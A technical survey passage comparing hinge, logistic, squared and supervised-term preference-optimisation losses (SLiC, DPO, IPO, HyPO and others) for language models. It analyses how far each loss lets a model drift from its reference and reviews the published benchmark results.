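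SLiC-HF's raw hinge also fits the max–min objective, but only if the reference model assigns equal probability to every text up to some maximum length. The KL penalty then rewards varied output and no longer favours the SFT model, so all information about what good text looks like has to come from the pairs and the targets. In SLiC-HF's scaling, where β = 1/δ, λ equals c.

The guarantee does not carry over to SLiC's hinge loss. Its proof treats L(r) as the negative log-likelihood of Bradley–Terry labels, so a reward function with nearly the best loss must predict nearly the right preference probabilities. The proof then converts those probabilities into reward differences, which works because the logistic curve has a minimum slope between −R and R. A hinge loss is not a likelihood, and it is flat past its threshold. Its best margin is the same for a narrow majority of raters as for a large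 one, so it can recover which output is better but not by how much. A theorem for SLiC would therefore need a different proof and probably a weaker conclusion.

### DPO with a supervised term in practice

Liu and colleagues tested their loss, which they call RPO, on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters. They used the preferred outputs as targets and trained a DPO model with otherwise identical settings. They trained one chat model on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and the other on a mixture of about 7,000 examples.

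| Measure | First model, DPO | First model, RPO | Second model, DPO | Second model, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.688 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| RPO's win rate against DPO, judged by GPT-4 | – | 56.0% | – | 54.0% |

The differences all favour RPO, but they are small. The direct comparison used 150 examples per model, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. The training curves are better evidence on displacement, because preferred outputs had notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO. Neither the curves nor the benchmarks measure KL.

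That result is a little surprising because the supervised term has such a small weight. Liu and colleagues set c to 0.005, so in the printed loss the term starts with 1% of the weight that DPO gives to each pair, and the two weights become equal only when βρ reaches about 5.3. In the RSO paper, by contrast, a weight of 500 hardly changed the scores. Either small supervised gradients add up over a run, or the code scales the terms differently from the formula.

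Others added similar terms for practical reasons. Pang and colleagues combined DPO with a supervised loss on preferred chains of reasoning in 2024, and Meta used the same kind of addition for Llama 3, with a weight of 0.2. Pal and colleagues took another route with DPOP, the loss behind their Smaug models. It subtracts a penalty from the normalised margin inside the DPO loss:

log(1 + exp(−β[ρ − α max(0, log P_ref(y+|x) − log P(y+|x))]))

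DPOP's penalty is a hinge on the preferred output, y+, alone. It is zero while y+ is at least as probable as under the reference model. When y+ falls below that level, the gradient of the bracketed term becomes (1 + α)g₊ − g₋, which has the same direction as the gradient for an unsaturated SLiC pair with λ = α and y+ as the target. DPOP therefore protects y+ when its probability has fallen below the reference level, and does not otherwise push the model to memorise it. Unlike SLiC-HF, DPOP needs a reference model.

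### Separate hinges for the two outputs

Two more recent losses combine likelihood protection with a point at which the push stops. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, proposed APO-hinge-zero, which has no cross-entropy term. It gives each output its own hinge relative to the reference model:

max(0, 1 − β log[P(y+|x)/P_ref(y+|x)]) + max(0, 1 + β log[P(y−|x)/P_ref(y−|x)])

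The paper's text puts the stopping point at 1/β, although the printed formula applies β twice. With the paper's β of 0.1, the loss pushes y+ up until its log-probability is 10 nats above its starting value and pushes y− down until it is 10 nats below. An equal fall in both log-probabilities now changes the loss, because y+ has its own target.

While both hinges are active, however, the gradient has the same direction as that of an ordinary hinge on the margin, so displacement can occur in the same way. Protection begins when y− reaches its limit and stops contributing to the gradient. After that, the loss only pushes y+ up, as a supervised term would, until y+ reaches its own limit.

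Yao and colleagues tested the loss on a single model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used GPT-4 to judge its answers against those of an older OpenAI model on 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

| Loss | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.92% | 16.39% |
| APO-zero, the smooth original | 34.02% | 15.68% |
| DPO | 34.41% | 15.02% |
| Normalised hinge | 34.60% | 16.37% |
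| APO-hinge-zero | 36.02% | 17.07% |
| APO-hinge-zero with a smoothed hinge | 34.10% | 12.67% |

The standard deviation of each win rate is about 1.7 points, so the 2-point gain over APO-zero could be noise. Yao and colleagues think they set β too high for the smoothed hinge, so the comparison with it does not isolate the effect of the hard cut-off. They did little tuning and measured no likelihoods.

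They credit the gain to saturation, which would let training concentrate on hard pairs. But they also report that at β = 0.1, most examples stayed in the sloping part of the hinge throughout training. If so, saturation can explain little of the result. When β was 1 or more, so many examples saturated early that learning stalled.

### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, went further and added three terms together, none of which uses a reference model:

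- a supervised term on the preferred output, with weight 0.1
- a penalty on very improbable tokens in the dispreferred output, also with weight 0.1
- a margin loss that reaches zero at a lead of 1.5

The second term averages softplus(−log q − 1.25)^2.5 over the output's tokens, where q is a token's probability and softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)) is a smooth version of max(0, z). Before weighting, this value is about 0.04 for a token with probability 0.9, 21 at 0.01 and 76 at 0.001. Afanasyev and Iov included the term because dispreferred answers often contain correct grammar and partly valid reasoning. It may also help y+ indirectly by limiting the push against y−, which lowers the likelihood of an entangled y+.

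With Δ as the lead, the margin loss is

max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5(Δ − 1))

Its push weakens from about 1.2 at Δ = 0 to 0.22 just before Δ = 1.5, and then stops. The paper's gradient analysis uses log-probabilities averaged per token. If Δ is averaged the same way, two 50-token outputs would need a margin of 75 nats in total log-probability, well above the 20 nats in the RSO experiments and the 1 nat in SLiC-HF.

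Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using a third of the data for fine-tuning and the rest for preference training. SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench for all three models, by 0.57 to 1.00 points. On Arena-Hard, another set of chat prompts, SLIME beat DPO on two models but scored 9.7 to DPO's 11.1 on Llama3.2-3B. They then removed one component at a time from the Gemma3-4B run.

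| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the supervised term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the penalty on dispreferred tokens | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Removing the supervised term lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.94 points, and removing the hard margin lowered it by 0.25. The margin result is weak evidence for comparing the two explanations of drift. Changing the exponent from 2.5 to 3.0 lowered the score by 0.49 points, more than removing any component except the supervised term, so much of the remaining variation may be noise. The sigmoid factor also flattens as the lead grows, so a version without the hard margin may still nearly stop increasing the lead.

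The drop of 0.94 points is harder to dismiss, but it measures benchmark quality, not drift. Afanasyev and Iov say that the supervised term prevents falling likelihoods and that the hard margin preserves KL constraints, but they report neither likelihoods nor KL divergence. They acknowledge that they tested only small models, with one training dataset and only in English, and that the loss function has seven settings to tune.

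### When a falling likelihood accompanies better quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* disputes the assumption, shared by all these designs, that a fall in the preferred output's probability is damage. If developers have already fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred outputs, those outputs resemble its own samples. The average change in their log-probability is then approximately the negative of the forward KL divergence, so every change to the model lowers their average log-probability, even a change that improves the model.

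The experiments support this account. When models were trained with DPO, IPO or the normalised hinge and no supervised term, win rates on held-out prompts rose at first as the likelihood of preferred outputs fell, and declined only after a certain point. The paper concludes that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement. But a fall is not necessary when preferred outputs are better than typical samples from the SFT model, because a model can then improve while making them more likely.

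The argument makes average log-probability a less reliable warning sign, but catastrophic displacement remains a concern. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, mostly because it moved to other spellings of the same word. The probability of "No" in Gemma-2B fell only from 0.65 to 0.44, but part of the loss went to "yes", so the size of a drop is not a measure of its harm. The argument also implies that a supervised term on SFT-like targets penalizes useful and harmful changes alike, so a large λ would keep the model from reaching peak quality.

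### Poor targets

A supervised term can only protect text that resembles its targets, and preferred outputs are sometimes poor targets. If a rater has to choose between two wrong solutions, the supervised term trains the model to produce a wrong one. In the SLiC-HF baselines, further fine-tuning on preferred outputs from other models helped much less than fine-tuning on the model's own best-ranked samples.

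The theorem has the same limit. Liu and colleagues explain that when preferred outputs serve as the baseline, coverage essentially requires those outputs to cover the policy P′ that the trained model should match. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will produce excellent answers if nobody wrote any.

If a model already writes better than its data, lowering the probability of both outputs may be the right response. Yao and colleagues describe an existing loss, APO-down, that is designed to do this, and it lowers the dispreferred output's probability more. The model can then favour text that it never saw in a pair.

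Qwen3-4B may have been such a model in the SLIME experiments. It had already learned to follow instructions and initially scored 5.95 on MT-Bench. Supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback lowered the score to 5.40, and SLIME then raised it to 5.93.

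## The case that only a penalty on the model's own samples controls drift

The hinge loss and the supervised term both act on texts that developers collected before training, but the reverse KL depends on what the model currently writes, which may not appear in any dataset. Some researchers therefore argue that a loss on fixed texts cannot keep the reverse KL small, and that developers have to sample from the model during training and penalise any departure from the reference model on those samples.

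### The same penalty on different samples

Let ℓ(y) = log P(y|x) − log P_ref(y|x) be the log-ratio for one output, so that ρ = ℓ(y+) − ℓ(y−). The reverse KL is the average of ℓ(y) over the model's own samples. A change in the parameters alters both ℓ and how often the model produces each output, so the gradient has two parts:

∇KL(P ‖ P_ref) = E over y from P of [∇log P(y|x)] + E over y from P of [ℓ(y) ∇log P(y|x)]

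The first average is zero, because probabilities always sum to one. Training does not change P_ref, so ∇log P(y|x) equals ∇ℓ(y), and ℓ∇ℓ is the gradient of ½ℓ². Therefore

∇KL(P ‖ P_ref) = E over y from P of [∇ ½ℓ(y)²]

where the gradient on the right treats the samples as given. A developer who samples from the current model and penalises the squared log-ratio of each sample is following the gradient of the reverse KL.

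Tang and colleagues state this identity with the pairwise ρ in place of ℓ. For two independent samples from the model, the cross terms average to zero, and the gradient of ½ρ² averages to twice the KL gradient. Their appendix omits the factor of 2, which affects only the strength of the penalty. Their expansion of a smooth preference loss near the start of training also contains a ρ² term, but averaged over the dataset's pairs. DPO and IPO thus contain roughly the right penalty, but apply it to the dataset's pairs instead of the model's own samples. The hinge loss has no such term because its second derivative at the start is zero.

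Policy B from the four-output example makes the difference concrete. It writes the fourth output 95% of the time, compared with 10% for the reference model, and the only training pair is y+ and y−. If each output has its own freely adjustable softmax score, a small gradient step changes the scores in these proportions:

| Term | y+ | y− | Third output | Fourth output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, already saturated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
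| ½ρ² on the training pair | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised term on SFT samples | +0.27 | +0.29 | +0.29 | −0.85 |
| Reverse KL, on policy B's own samples | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.23 |

The squared penalty on the training pair shrinks that pair's margin and does not change the fourth output's score. The reverse KL lowers the fourth score and raises the others. The supervised term does the same even more strongly, so it also affects unseen text.

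The better objection is that a low supervised loss puts no upper limit on the reverse KL, because the model can still produce text that the SFT model would almost never write. In the earlier example, a model produces one strange 100-token text 10% of the time, and the reverse KL is about 6.6 nats. If that text were 1,000 tokens long, the reverse KL would be about 69 nats, while the forward KL would stay at 0.11.

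### A counterexample with shifted distributions

The dataset penalty and the reverse KL are both zero when the model equals the reference, but Tang and colleagues built a small example to show that reducing one may not reduce the other. Their reference is a mixture of three normal distributions on a line, centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model is the same mixture shifted by a trainable amount c. The data come from three narrower humps with centres chosen at random.

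As c varies from −1 to 1, the squared penalty on the data has several minima, some far from c = 0. Gradient descent on that penalty can settle in one of these distant minima and leave the KL large. The parameters are ad hoc, but Tang and colleagues report that finding such a case takes no more than about five attempts.

A simplified version shows the cause. Suppose the data come in equal shares from humps at 0 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model has shifted by c = 0.8. Two of the model's humps sit where the reference also has humps, so the log-ratios on the data are small and ½ρ² averages only about 0.08. Its third hump is at 1.6, where the dataset has no points and the reference has almost no probability, so the reverse KL is about 9.6 nats. To return to c = 0, the model would have to pass through shifts at which the dataset penalty is higher.

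A language model can move in far more directions than this one-parameter model, so it may not get trapped in the same way. Still, the example shows that lowering the dataset penalty does not always lower the KL.

### Measurements on a summarisation task

Tang and colleagues then trained language models of about 700 million parameters on human-labelled pairs of summaries, starting each run at the reference model and using a fixed β. They measured the squared penalty on the dataset and the KL on generated summaries.

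With the squared loss, the squared penalty and the KL rose together when β was large, but when β was small the penalty grew quickly and the KL no longer followed it closely. This agrees with the Gaussian example, where the two penalties also behave alike near the starting point and differ further away. Results for the other losses were similar, though the KL varied slightly more under the logistic loss. This comparison used the normalised hinge loss, without a supervised term.

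In the range where the two quantities tracked each other, the KL rose from about 0.3 to 32 nats and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Both rose about a hundredfold, so the variation in KL, which Tang and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude more drastic, was larger only in absolute terms. A developer who knew the conversion factor could still use the squared penalty to estimate the KL within this range.

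The size of the factor is more worrying than the variation. If the pairs had come from the trained model and the log-ratios were roughly normal, the squared penalty, ½ρ², would average about twice the KL. The measured KL was about ten times the squared penalty, or 20 times what that ratio would give for the dataset pairs. Unless the plots scale the two quantities differently, the models had changed much more on their own summaries than on the dataset's.

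### How little the pairs determine

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains this freedom by counting constraints. Each training pair constrains one number, its margin. The paper's dataset has 92,000 pairs, but a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary can write about 10²³⁵ different 50-token summaries of a single post. So the pairs leave almost everything about the model's distribution undetermined.

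Formally, the pairs form a matrix with one row per pair and one column for each combination of prompt and output. Each row has +1 for the preferred output, −1 for the dispreferred one and zeros elsewhere. The loss stays the same under any change to the log-ratios that this matrix maps to zero. If such a change lowers the probability of an output in the data, the lost probability can move to an output that is not in the data.

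The paper gives an example with three outputs and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. This is true whether they have half the probability each or almost none, with the rest on y₃.

Both log-probabilities in a pair can fall by the same amount without changing the margin, whether or not any labels conflict. The paper presents conflicting labels as a way to meet a condition that is otherwise hard to satisfy, but they matter for DPO only because its loss has no finite minimum without them.

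A supervised term changes this result. If every probability could vary freely, the minimum of SLiC-HF's loss on a training prompt would put nearly all the probability on the target and none on unseen outputs. In practice, training stops far from that minimum, and neither part of the loss covers prompts outside the training set. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lists a bias toward responses outside the data as a weakness of DPO-type methods, but it also finds that adding a supervised term improved DPO's results.

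The tree experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives some empirical support to the counting argument. At β of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, probability concentrated on a few of the unseen paths. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings put different amounts of probability on those paths, as expected if the loss has many solutions.

### What the data would have to cover

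Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, asked what data an offline method would need. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model and define two conditions:

- Global coverage: for every possible policy P, the ratio P(y|x)/P_ref(y|x) never exceeds some constant C.
- Local coverage: the ratio has such a limit for every policy within a given reverse KL of the reference.

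DPO's guarantee needs global coverage. Let ε be the mean squared error, on reference samples, of the reward that the trained model implies. The model's shortfall on the RLHF objective is then at most of order C√ε, where C is the coverage constant. A language model never gives a text zero probability, so some C always exists, but it is at least one divided by the probability of the least likely text. If that text has 50 tokens with a probability of one in a million each, C is at least 10³⁰⁰ and the bound is useless.

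Without global coverage, a tiny error in the implied reward can make the reverse KL infinite. Suppose the reference model produces only y₁ and y₂, and the trained model's implied reward is too low by 0.01 on both. At β = 0.1, each output then has exp(−0.1) times its optimal probability, which leaves 9.5% of the probability for other outputs. If that goes to y₃, which the reference never produces, the reverse KL is infinite.

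Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for IPO and conjecture that it extends to other offline losses. It does extend to the hinge loss, which doesn't change when the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ shrink by the same factor. A supervised term on reference samples does penalize this shift, but moving 9.5% of the probability to y₃ raises the cross-entropy by only 0.1 nats.

The claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF assumes that the implied reward is right for every possible output. Song and colleagues point out that supervised learning can at best make this reward accurate on average over text like the training data. Papers still commonly describe DPO as implicitly incorporating KL regularisation of strength β, as *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) does.

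RLHF needs only local coverage because its penalty limits the reverse KL directly. If all learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the reverse KL at the optimum is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF could fail as DPO does if the reward model gave y₃ an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while nothing comparable limits a language model's log-ratios.

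The bound for RLHF can also be loose. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows 20 nats of reverse KL. With that much divergence, an output that the trained model writes half the time could be around e⁴⁰ times as probable under that model as under the reference.

Shifting probability to unseen text can be useful. In one simulation, Song and colleagues represented 100 outputs with 16 shared features and left the best output out of the training data. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made that output more likely, even as the preferred outputs in the data became less likely. When the outputs shared no features, DPO still raised the average probability of unseen outputs, but without any information about which were good. A KL penalty would limit both useful and harmful extrapolation.

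### DPO with an on-policy KL penalty

HyPO, a hybrid method from Song and colleagues, combines DPO's loss on the fixed pairs with a penalty κ · KL(P ‖ P_ref). At each training step, the current model also generates outputs for prompts from the dataset. The algorithm computes each sample's log-ratio ℓ(y) and uses ℓ(y)∇log P(y|x) as the gradient of the penalty, as in the identity above. The method needs no labels for these samples and no reward model.

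They compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two Pythia models, one epoch of training and three random seeds.

| Model | Method | Reverse KL (nats) | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.90 | 42.17% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 27.07 | 46.44% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 68.95 | 44.39% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 48.98 | 50.50% |

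The penalty cut the KL by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, well outside the variation between seeds, which was at most about 4 nats. In a longer test of five epochs, the larger model also stayed closer to the reference under HyPO than under DPO.

This is the most direct evidence for sampling, but it does not show that sampling is necessary. DPO with a larger β, or stopped earlier, might also have reached 49 nats, and the table does not compare the methods at equal KL. HyPO also did not keep the models very close to their starting point, since 49 nats is nearly one nat per token for summaries limited to 53 tokens. Its win rate remained below PPO's, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that their theory may not explain all the gains from online RLHF.

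The penalty does not depend on the preference loss, so a developer could also add it to SLiC's hinge loss. Song and colleagues tested it only with DPO.

### Adaptive control on fixed pairs

More recent work on KL control has often changed the reference model's influence without taking new samples. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) adjust DPO's β for each pair. They approximate the model that a slightly lower β would have produced by moving the current next-token scores away from the reference model's, and the model that a slightly higher β would have produced by moving them closer. They train on the pair with the lower β if its raw margin rises steadily as β falls, and with the higher β if the margin rises as β increases.

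On a dialogue task with a 2-billion-parameter model, this method reached a higher best win rate than DPO. It also reached similar quality with less KL than a method that periodically replaces the reference model. The method is more efficient, but it sets no limit on drift. In another experiment, KL grew faster when Lee and colleagues allowed larger adjustments to β. All the adjustments depend on fixed pairs, so a model could still drift on text unlike any of them.

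*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the pull toward the reference conditional. Its method, Hybrid-DPO, keeps DPO's comparison when the reference model ranks a pair correctly or neutrally, and changes it when the reference prefers the wrong output. The paper also calls the method HyPO, but it has no on-policy KL penalty. The change is meant to prevent a normalised loss from being nearly satisfied while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. SLiC-HF's raw hinge does not have this problem.

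### Where training starts and when it stops

In reply to their own objection, Tang and colleagues point out that offline training always starts at the reference model, where the two penalties agree best. Training may therefore not reach a solution with a huge KL, even if one exists. In the four-output example with free scores, small gradient steps led to a model close to policy A, although policy B also had zero hinge loss.

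A small learning rate and early stopping limit how far training moves the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models with a weak KL constraint often performed best after a quarter of an epoch, while their KL kept rising. Developers can choose when to stop by measuring the KL on a few samples, without training on them. Measuring it at ten checkpoints on 256 prompts, the number that paper used for evaluation, would take 2,560 samples. Drawing one fresh sample for each of the paper's 92,000 training pairs would take about 36 times as many.

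Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments also support this reply, since their on-policy KL penalty gave no better true quality at a given KL than early stopping did. But early stopping limits every change to the model, including useful ones, and it works only if someone measures drift or quality during the run.

### Fresh pairs from the current model

Changing the pairs can also narrow the gap. SLiC-HF's "sample and rank" variant draws them from the SFT model, so they match the model's own samples at the first step but gradually diverge as training continues. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* goes further with online versions of IPO, DPO and SLiC, in which a learned preference model labels newly generated outputs.

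The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises a separate comparison in which online training produced better outputs than offline training across several types of loss, and using larger models did not close the gap. Models trained offline were better at classifying pairs but worse at writing. But fresh pairs also carry a risk. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that repeated training on labels from the same AI annotator can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

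Sampling new pairs from the current model limits drift less under the hinge than under the squared loss. Expanding (βρ − 1)² gives a β²ρ² term, and on independent samples from the current model its gradient is 4β² times that of the reverse KL. Online IPO therefore includes a true KL penalty. The hinge has no ρ² term, so it gains no such penalty from new pairs. It lowers the likelihood of a strange text if the annotator rejects it. But if the annotator prefers the text, the normalised hinge raises its likelihood until the margin reaches 1/β, and nothing in the loss then pulls it back.

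### The cost of sampling

SLiC was designed to avoid generating text during training. A model generates one token at a time, so a 50-token summary takes about 50 successive passes through the network, whereas scoring an existing summary takes one. HyPO generates samples at every update and also has to keep a copy of the SFT model to score them.

The main difficulty with HyPO is that, like PPO, it cannot generate its samples in advance. The amount of text is a smaller problem, because HyPO needs one new sample per training pair, while SLiC-HF's "sample and rank" variant generates eight per post.

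Like offline DPO, HyPO can still train on response pairs from any model, because only its KL penalty needs text generated by the current model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts the ability to use responses from any model as an advantage of DPO.

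## Whether hinge, logistic and squared losses drift differently in experiments

Two studies each trained the same starting models with hinge, logistic and squared losses, and measured how far training moved them. Tang and colleagues used T5 models, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used Pythia models. Both used the normalised hinge without a supervised term, so neither tested the loss in SLiC-HF. The RSO paper includes a raw hinge, but it compares only the quality of the outputs.

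### KL at the same β

Tang and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries with the six losses from their bandit test. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a "gold" model in place of human raters. Theirs had 11 billion parameters, and they used it to relabel every training pair. They later used it to compare the trained models' summaries with those of a fixed opponent, which had been trained online against the gold model. For each loss, they tried values of β from 0.01 to 100 and two learning rates, and they tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to step 20,000.

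When β was small, the median KL during training was about the same for all six losses. When β was large, the squared loss and the squared hinge had the lowest KL, the hinge was in the middle, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses had the highest.

The agreement at small β is almost inevitable. At β = 0.01, a pair whose margin has grown by 10 nats has only reached u = 0.1. The gradient on that pair's margin is still 95% of its initial size under the logistic loss, 90% under the squared loss and 100% under the hinge. Each loss therefore weights the pairs nearly equally, and Adafactor, the optimiser in these experiments, removes most of the difference in overall gradient size between the losses. At β = 10, the hinge's threshold is only 0.1 nats, so pairs can reach it early, and the shape of the loss around that point affects the rest of the run.

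Tang and colleagues attribute the order at large β to how strongly each loss regularises, but their expansion around the starting point doesn't predict that order. The table lists the expansion's ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|, where a higher value means more restraint, and the best margin when 90% of labels favour y+. Both columns were calculated for this report from the formulas.

| Loss | Ratio at the start | Best u with 90% agreement | Observed KL at large β |
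|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 0.80 | lowest |
| Squared hinge | 1 | 0.80 | lowest |
| Hinge | 0 | 1.00 | middle |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.10 | highest |
| Logistic | 1/2 | 2.20 | highest |
| Savage | 1/2 | 2.20 | highest |

Ranking the losses by the ratio puts both the exponential loss and the hinge in the wrong place, whereas ranking them by their best margins gives the observed order. The 90% agreement is an assumption, but the order is the same for any agreement above about 88%. Agreement that high is plausible when a single model labels all the pairs.

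The squared loss probably drifts less than the hinge because its gradient shrinks as a pair approaches the target, whereas the hinge's gradient stays constant up to the threshold. The squared loss also pulls pairs back once they pass u = 1. If this pull were the main restraint, the squared hinge should have drifted further, since it lacks the pull but is otherwise identical, yet both had low KL.

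*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human-labelled pairs of Reddit summaries, for one epoch at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

All three losses led to overoptimisation, in which the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. DPO and the hinge behaved much alike. IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same β and lost less quality, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same settings, and their win rates began to fall almost immediately. In a smaller test with Gemma2-2B on dialogue data, which did not include IPO, DPO and the hinge showed the same rise and fall.

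The hinge loss drifted less than the logistic loss in one study and about as much in the other, possibly because the length of training differed. With batches of 32, Tang and colleagues' 20,000 steps would cover a dataset of this size about seven times, whereas the Pythia models were trained on each pair once. In a single pass at small β, few pairs may reach the hinge's threshold, and until they do, the two losses update the model in similar ways.

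IPO's lower KL at a given β could also be partly due to notation. If the Pythia code used a target of 1/(2β) instead of the 1/β printed in the paper, IPO's target was half the hinge's margin.

### Quality at the same KL

A loss would have an advantage if it produced better outputs at the same KL. A lower KL at a given β matters little if a developer can match it with another loss by raising β or stopping earlier.

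Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL for every checkpoint. The curves for the six losses nearly coincided, each peaking at a similar win rate and KL before falling. The best β, however, was about 1 for the squared loss and squared hinge and about 10 for the others. They conclude that any of these losses can reach a given level of quality with a suitable β and stopping point. The exponential loss did slightly better than the rest, but they doubt that the difference is statistically significant.

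The paper is inconsistent about the best β for the logistic loss, giving it as about 1 in one passage and about 10 in another. The first value refers to performance over the whole of training and the second to the 90th percentile of checkpoints, which may explain the difference. Every β mentioned in the text is a power of ten, so 1 and 10 may have been adjacent values in the sweep. A sweep that coarse can't test the prediction that the logistic loss needs twice the β of the squared loss.

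The paper also gives the size of the trained models as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. The second figure is probably a mistake, because the paper describes the model as T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters in the RSO paper. It also gives the number of training steps as both 20,000 and 200,000. These inconsistencies don't favour one loss over another if all the runs shared the same settings, but they make the experiment hard to reproduce.

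The win rates for the different losses could differ by a few points without the curves showing it. Each win rate was measured on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, and the prompts came from the training set. Some of the overlap between the curves also comes from the small-β runs, where the losses could hardly differ.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and used PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries. All the losses again reached similar peaks, with β between 0.1 and 1. At β = 0.1, models trained with different losses won about equally often against one another. The best β was therefore around ten times smaller than in the first experiment, although the task was the same. The labels, the judge and the opponent had all changed, and together these changes moved the best β about as much as switching from the squared to the logistic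 loss did in the first experiment.

IPO's milder decline in the Pythia experiments doesn't contradict this. IPO might have followed the same curve as DPO and the hinge without going as far along it, and a model can't show a decline at a KL it never reaches. A higher win rate for IPO at equal KL would be better evidence of an advantage, but the paper's conclusion is about KL and overoptimisation at the same β.

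In one of the Pythia experiments, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length penalty to DPO in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the win rate at a given KL, and at low KL the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one. Overoptimisation persisted and may have become worse. The relation between KL and quality is therefore not fixed for a given model and dataset. A term that acts on something other than the margin can change it, so SLiC's supervised term might too.

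Yao and colleagues' 2025 tests also put DPO and the normalised hinge within 0.2 points of each other, but without measuring KL.

### The raw hinge in the RSO comparison

In the RSO paper, Liu and colleagues combined three losses (logistic, normalised hinge and raw hinge) with three sources of training pairs. None of the losses had a supervised term. Both hinges stopped at a margin of 20 nats, measured on the normalised margin for the first and the raw margin for the second.

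The first source was human-labelled pairs, and the second was SFT samples that an 11-billion-parameter ranking model had put in order. The third was RSO's own method, rejection sampling. The SFT model generates 64 outputs for each prompt, and the algorithm goes through them repeatedly, accepting each with probability

exp((r − r_max)/0.5)

until it has eight. The reward r is the ranking model's log-odds that the output beats a baseline, and r_max is the highest reward among the candidates still available. An output with a reward 1 below the best has about a 14% chance of acceptance. The accepted outputs approximate samples from the optimal RLHF model, so the training pairs resemble what the model should eventually write.

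The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against human-written summaries or the preferred dialogue responses. The "gold" model is a second reward model, and PaLM 2-L is again an independent judge. In the news test, the models started from the Reddit SFT model and were trained without any news summaries written or rated by people.

| Pairs | Loss | Reddit, ranking model | Reddit, gold model | Reddit, PaLM 2-L | Dialogue, PaLM 2-L | News, PaLM 2-L |
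|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | Logistic | 84.35 | 76.09 | 67.72 | 24.01 | 37.36 |
| Human-labelled | Normalised hinge | 83.93 | 76.43 | 66.63 | 22.89 | 33.91 |
| Human-labelled | Raw hinge | 86.92 | 79.76 | 60.54 | 15.69 | 33.63 |
| SFT samples | Logistic | 88.63 | 78.14 | 69.02 | 39.56 | 38.63 |
| SFT samples | Normalised hinge | 88.04 | 76.57 | 68.46 | 35.96 | 40.63 |
| SFT samples | Raw hinge | 90.15 | 80.19 | 67.34 | 30.66 | 33.21 |
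| Rejection sampling | Logistic | 92.37 | 82.22 | 71.86 | 40.98 | 39.71 |
| Rejection sampling | Normalised hinge | 92.80 | 83.45 | 70.84 | 38.58 | 42.18 |
| Rejection sampling | Raw hinge | 93.36 | 84.40 | 69.26 | 32.56 | 35.46 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss and the normalised hinge perform similarly. PaLM 2-L did score the logistic loss higher in all six comparisons on Reddit and dialogue, by 0.6 to 3.6 points, but it scored the normalised hinge higher in two of the three on news. Human raters gave the two losses similar average quality scores with rejection-sampled pairs, at 4.02 and 3.97 out of 5 on Reddit, and 3.37 and 3.60 on dialogue. Each rater compared models trained on different pairs with the same loss, so these averages compare the losses only indirectly.

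Replacing human-labelled pairs with rejection-sampled ones made a larger difference, raising PaLM 2-L's score by about 4 points on Reddit and 16 on dialogue under both losses.

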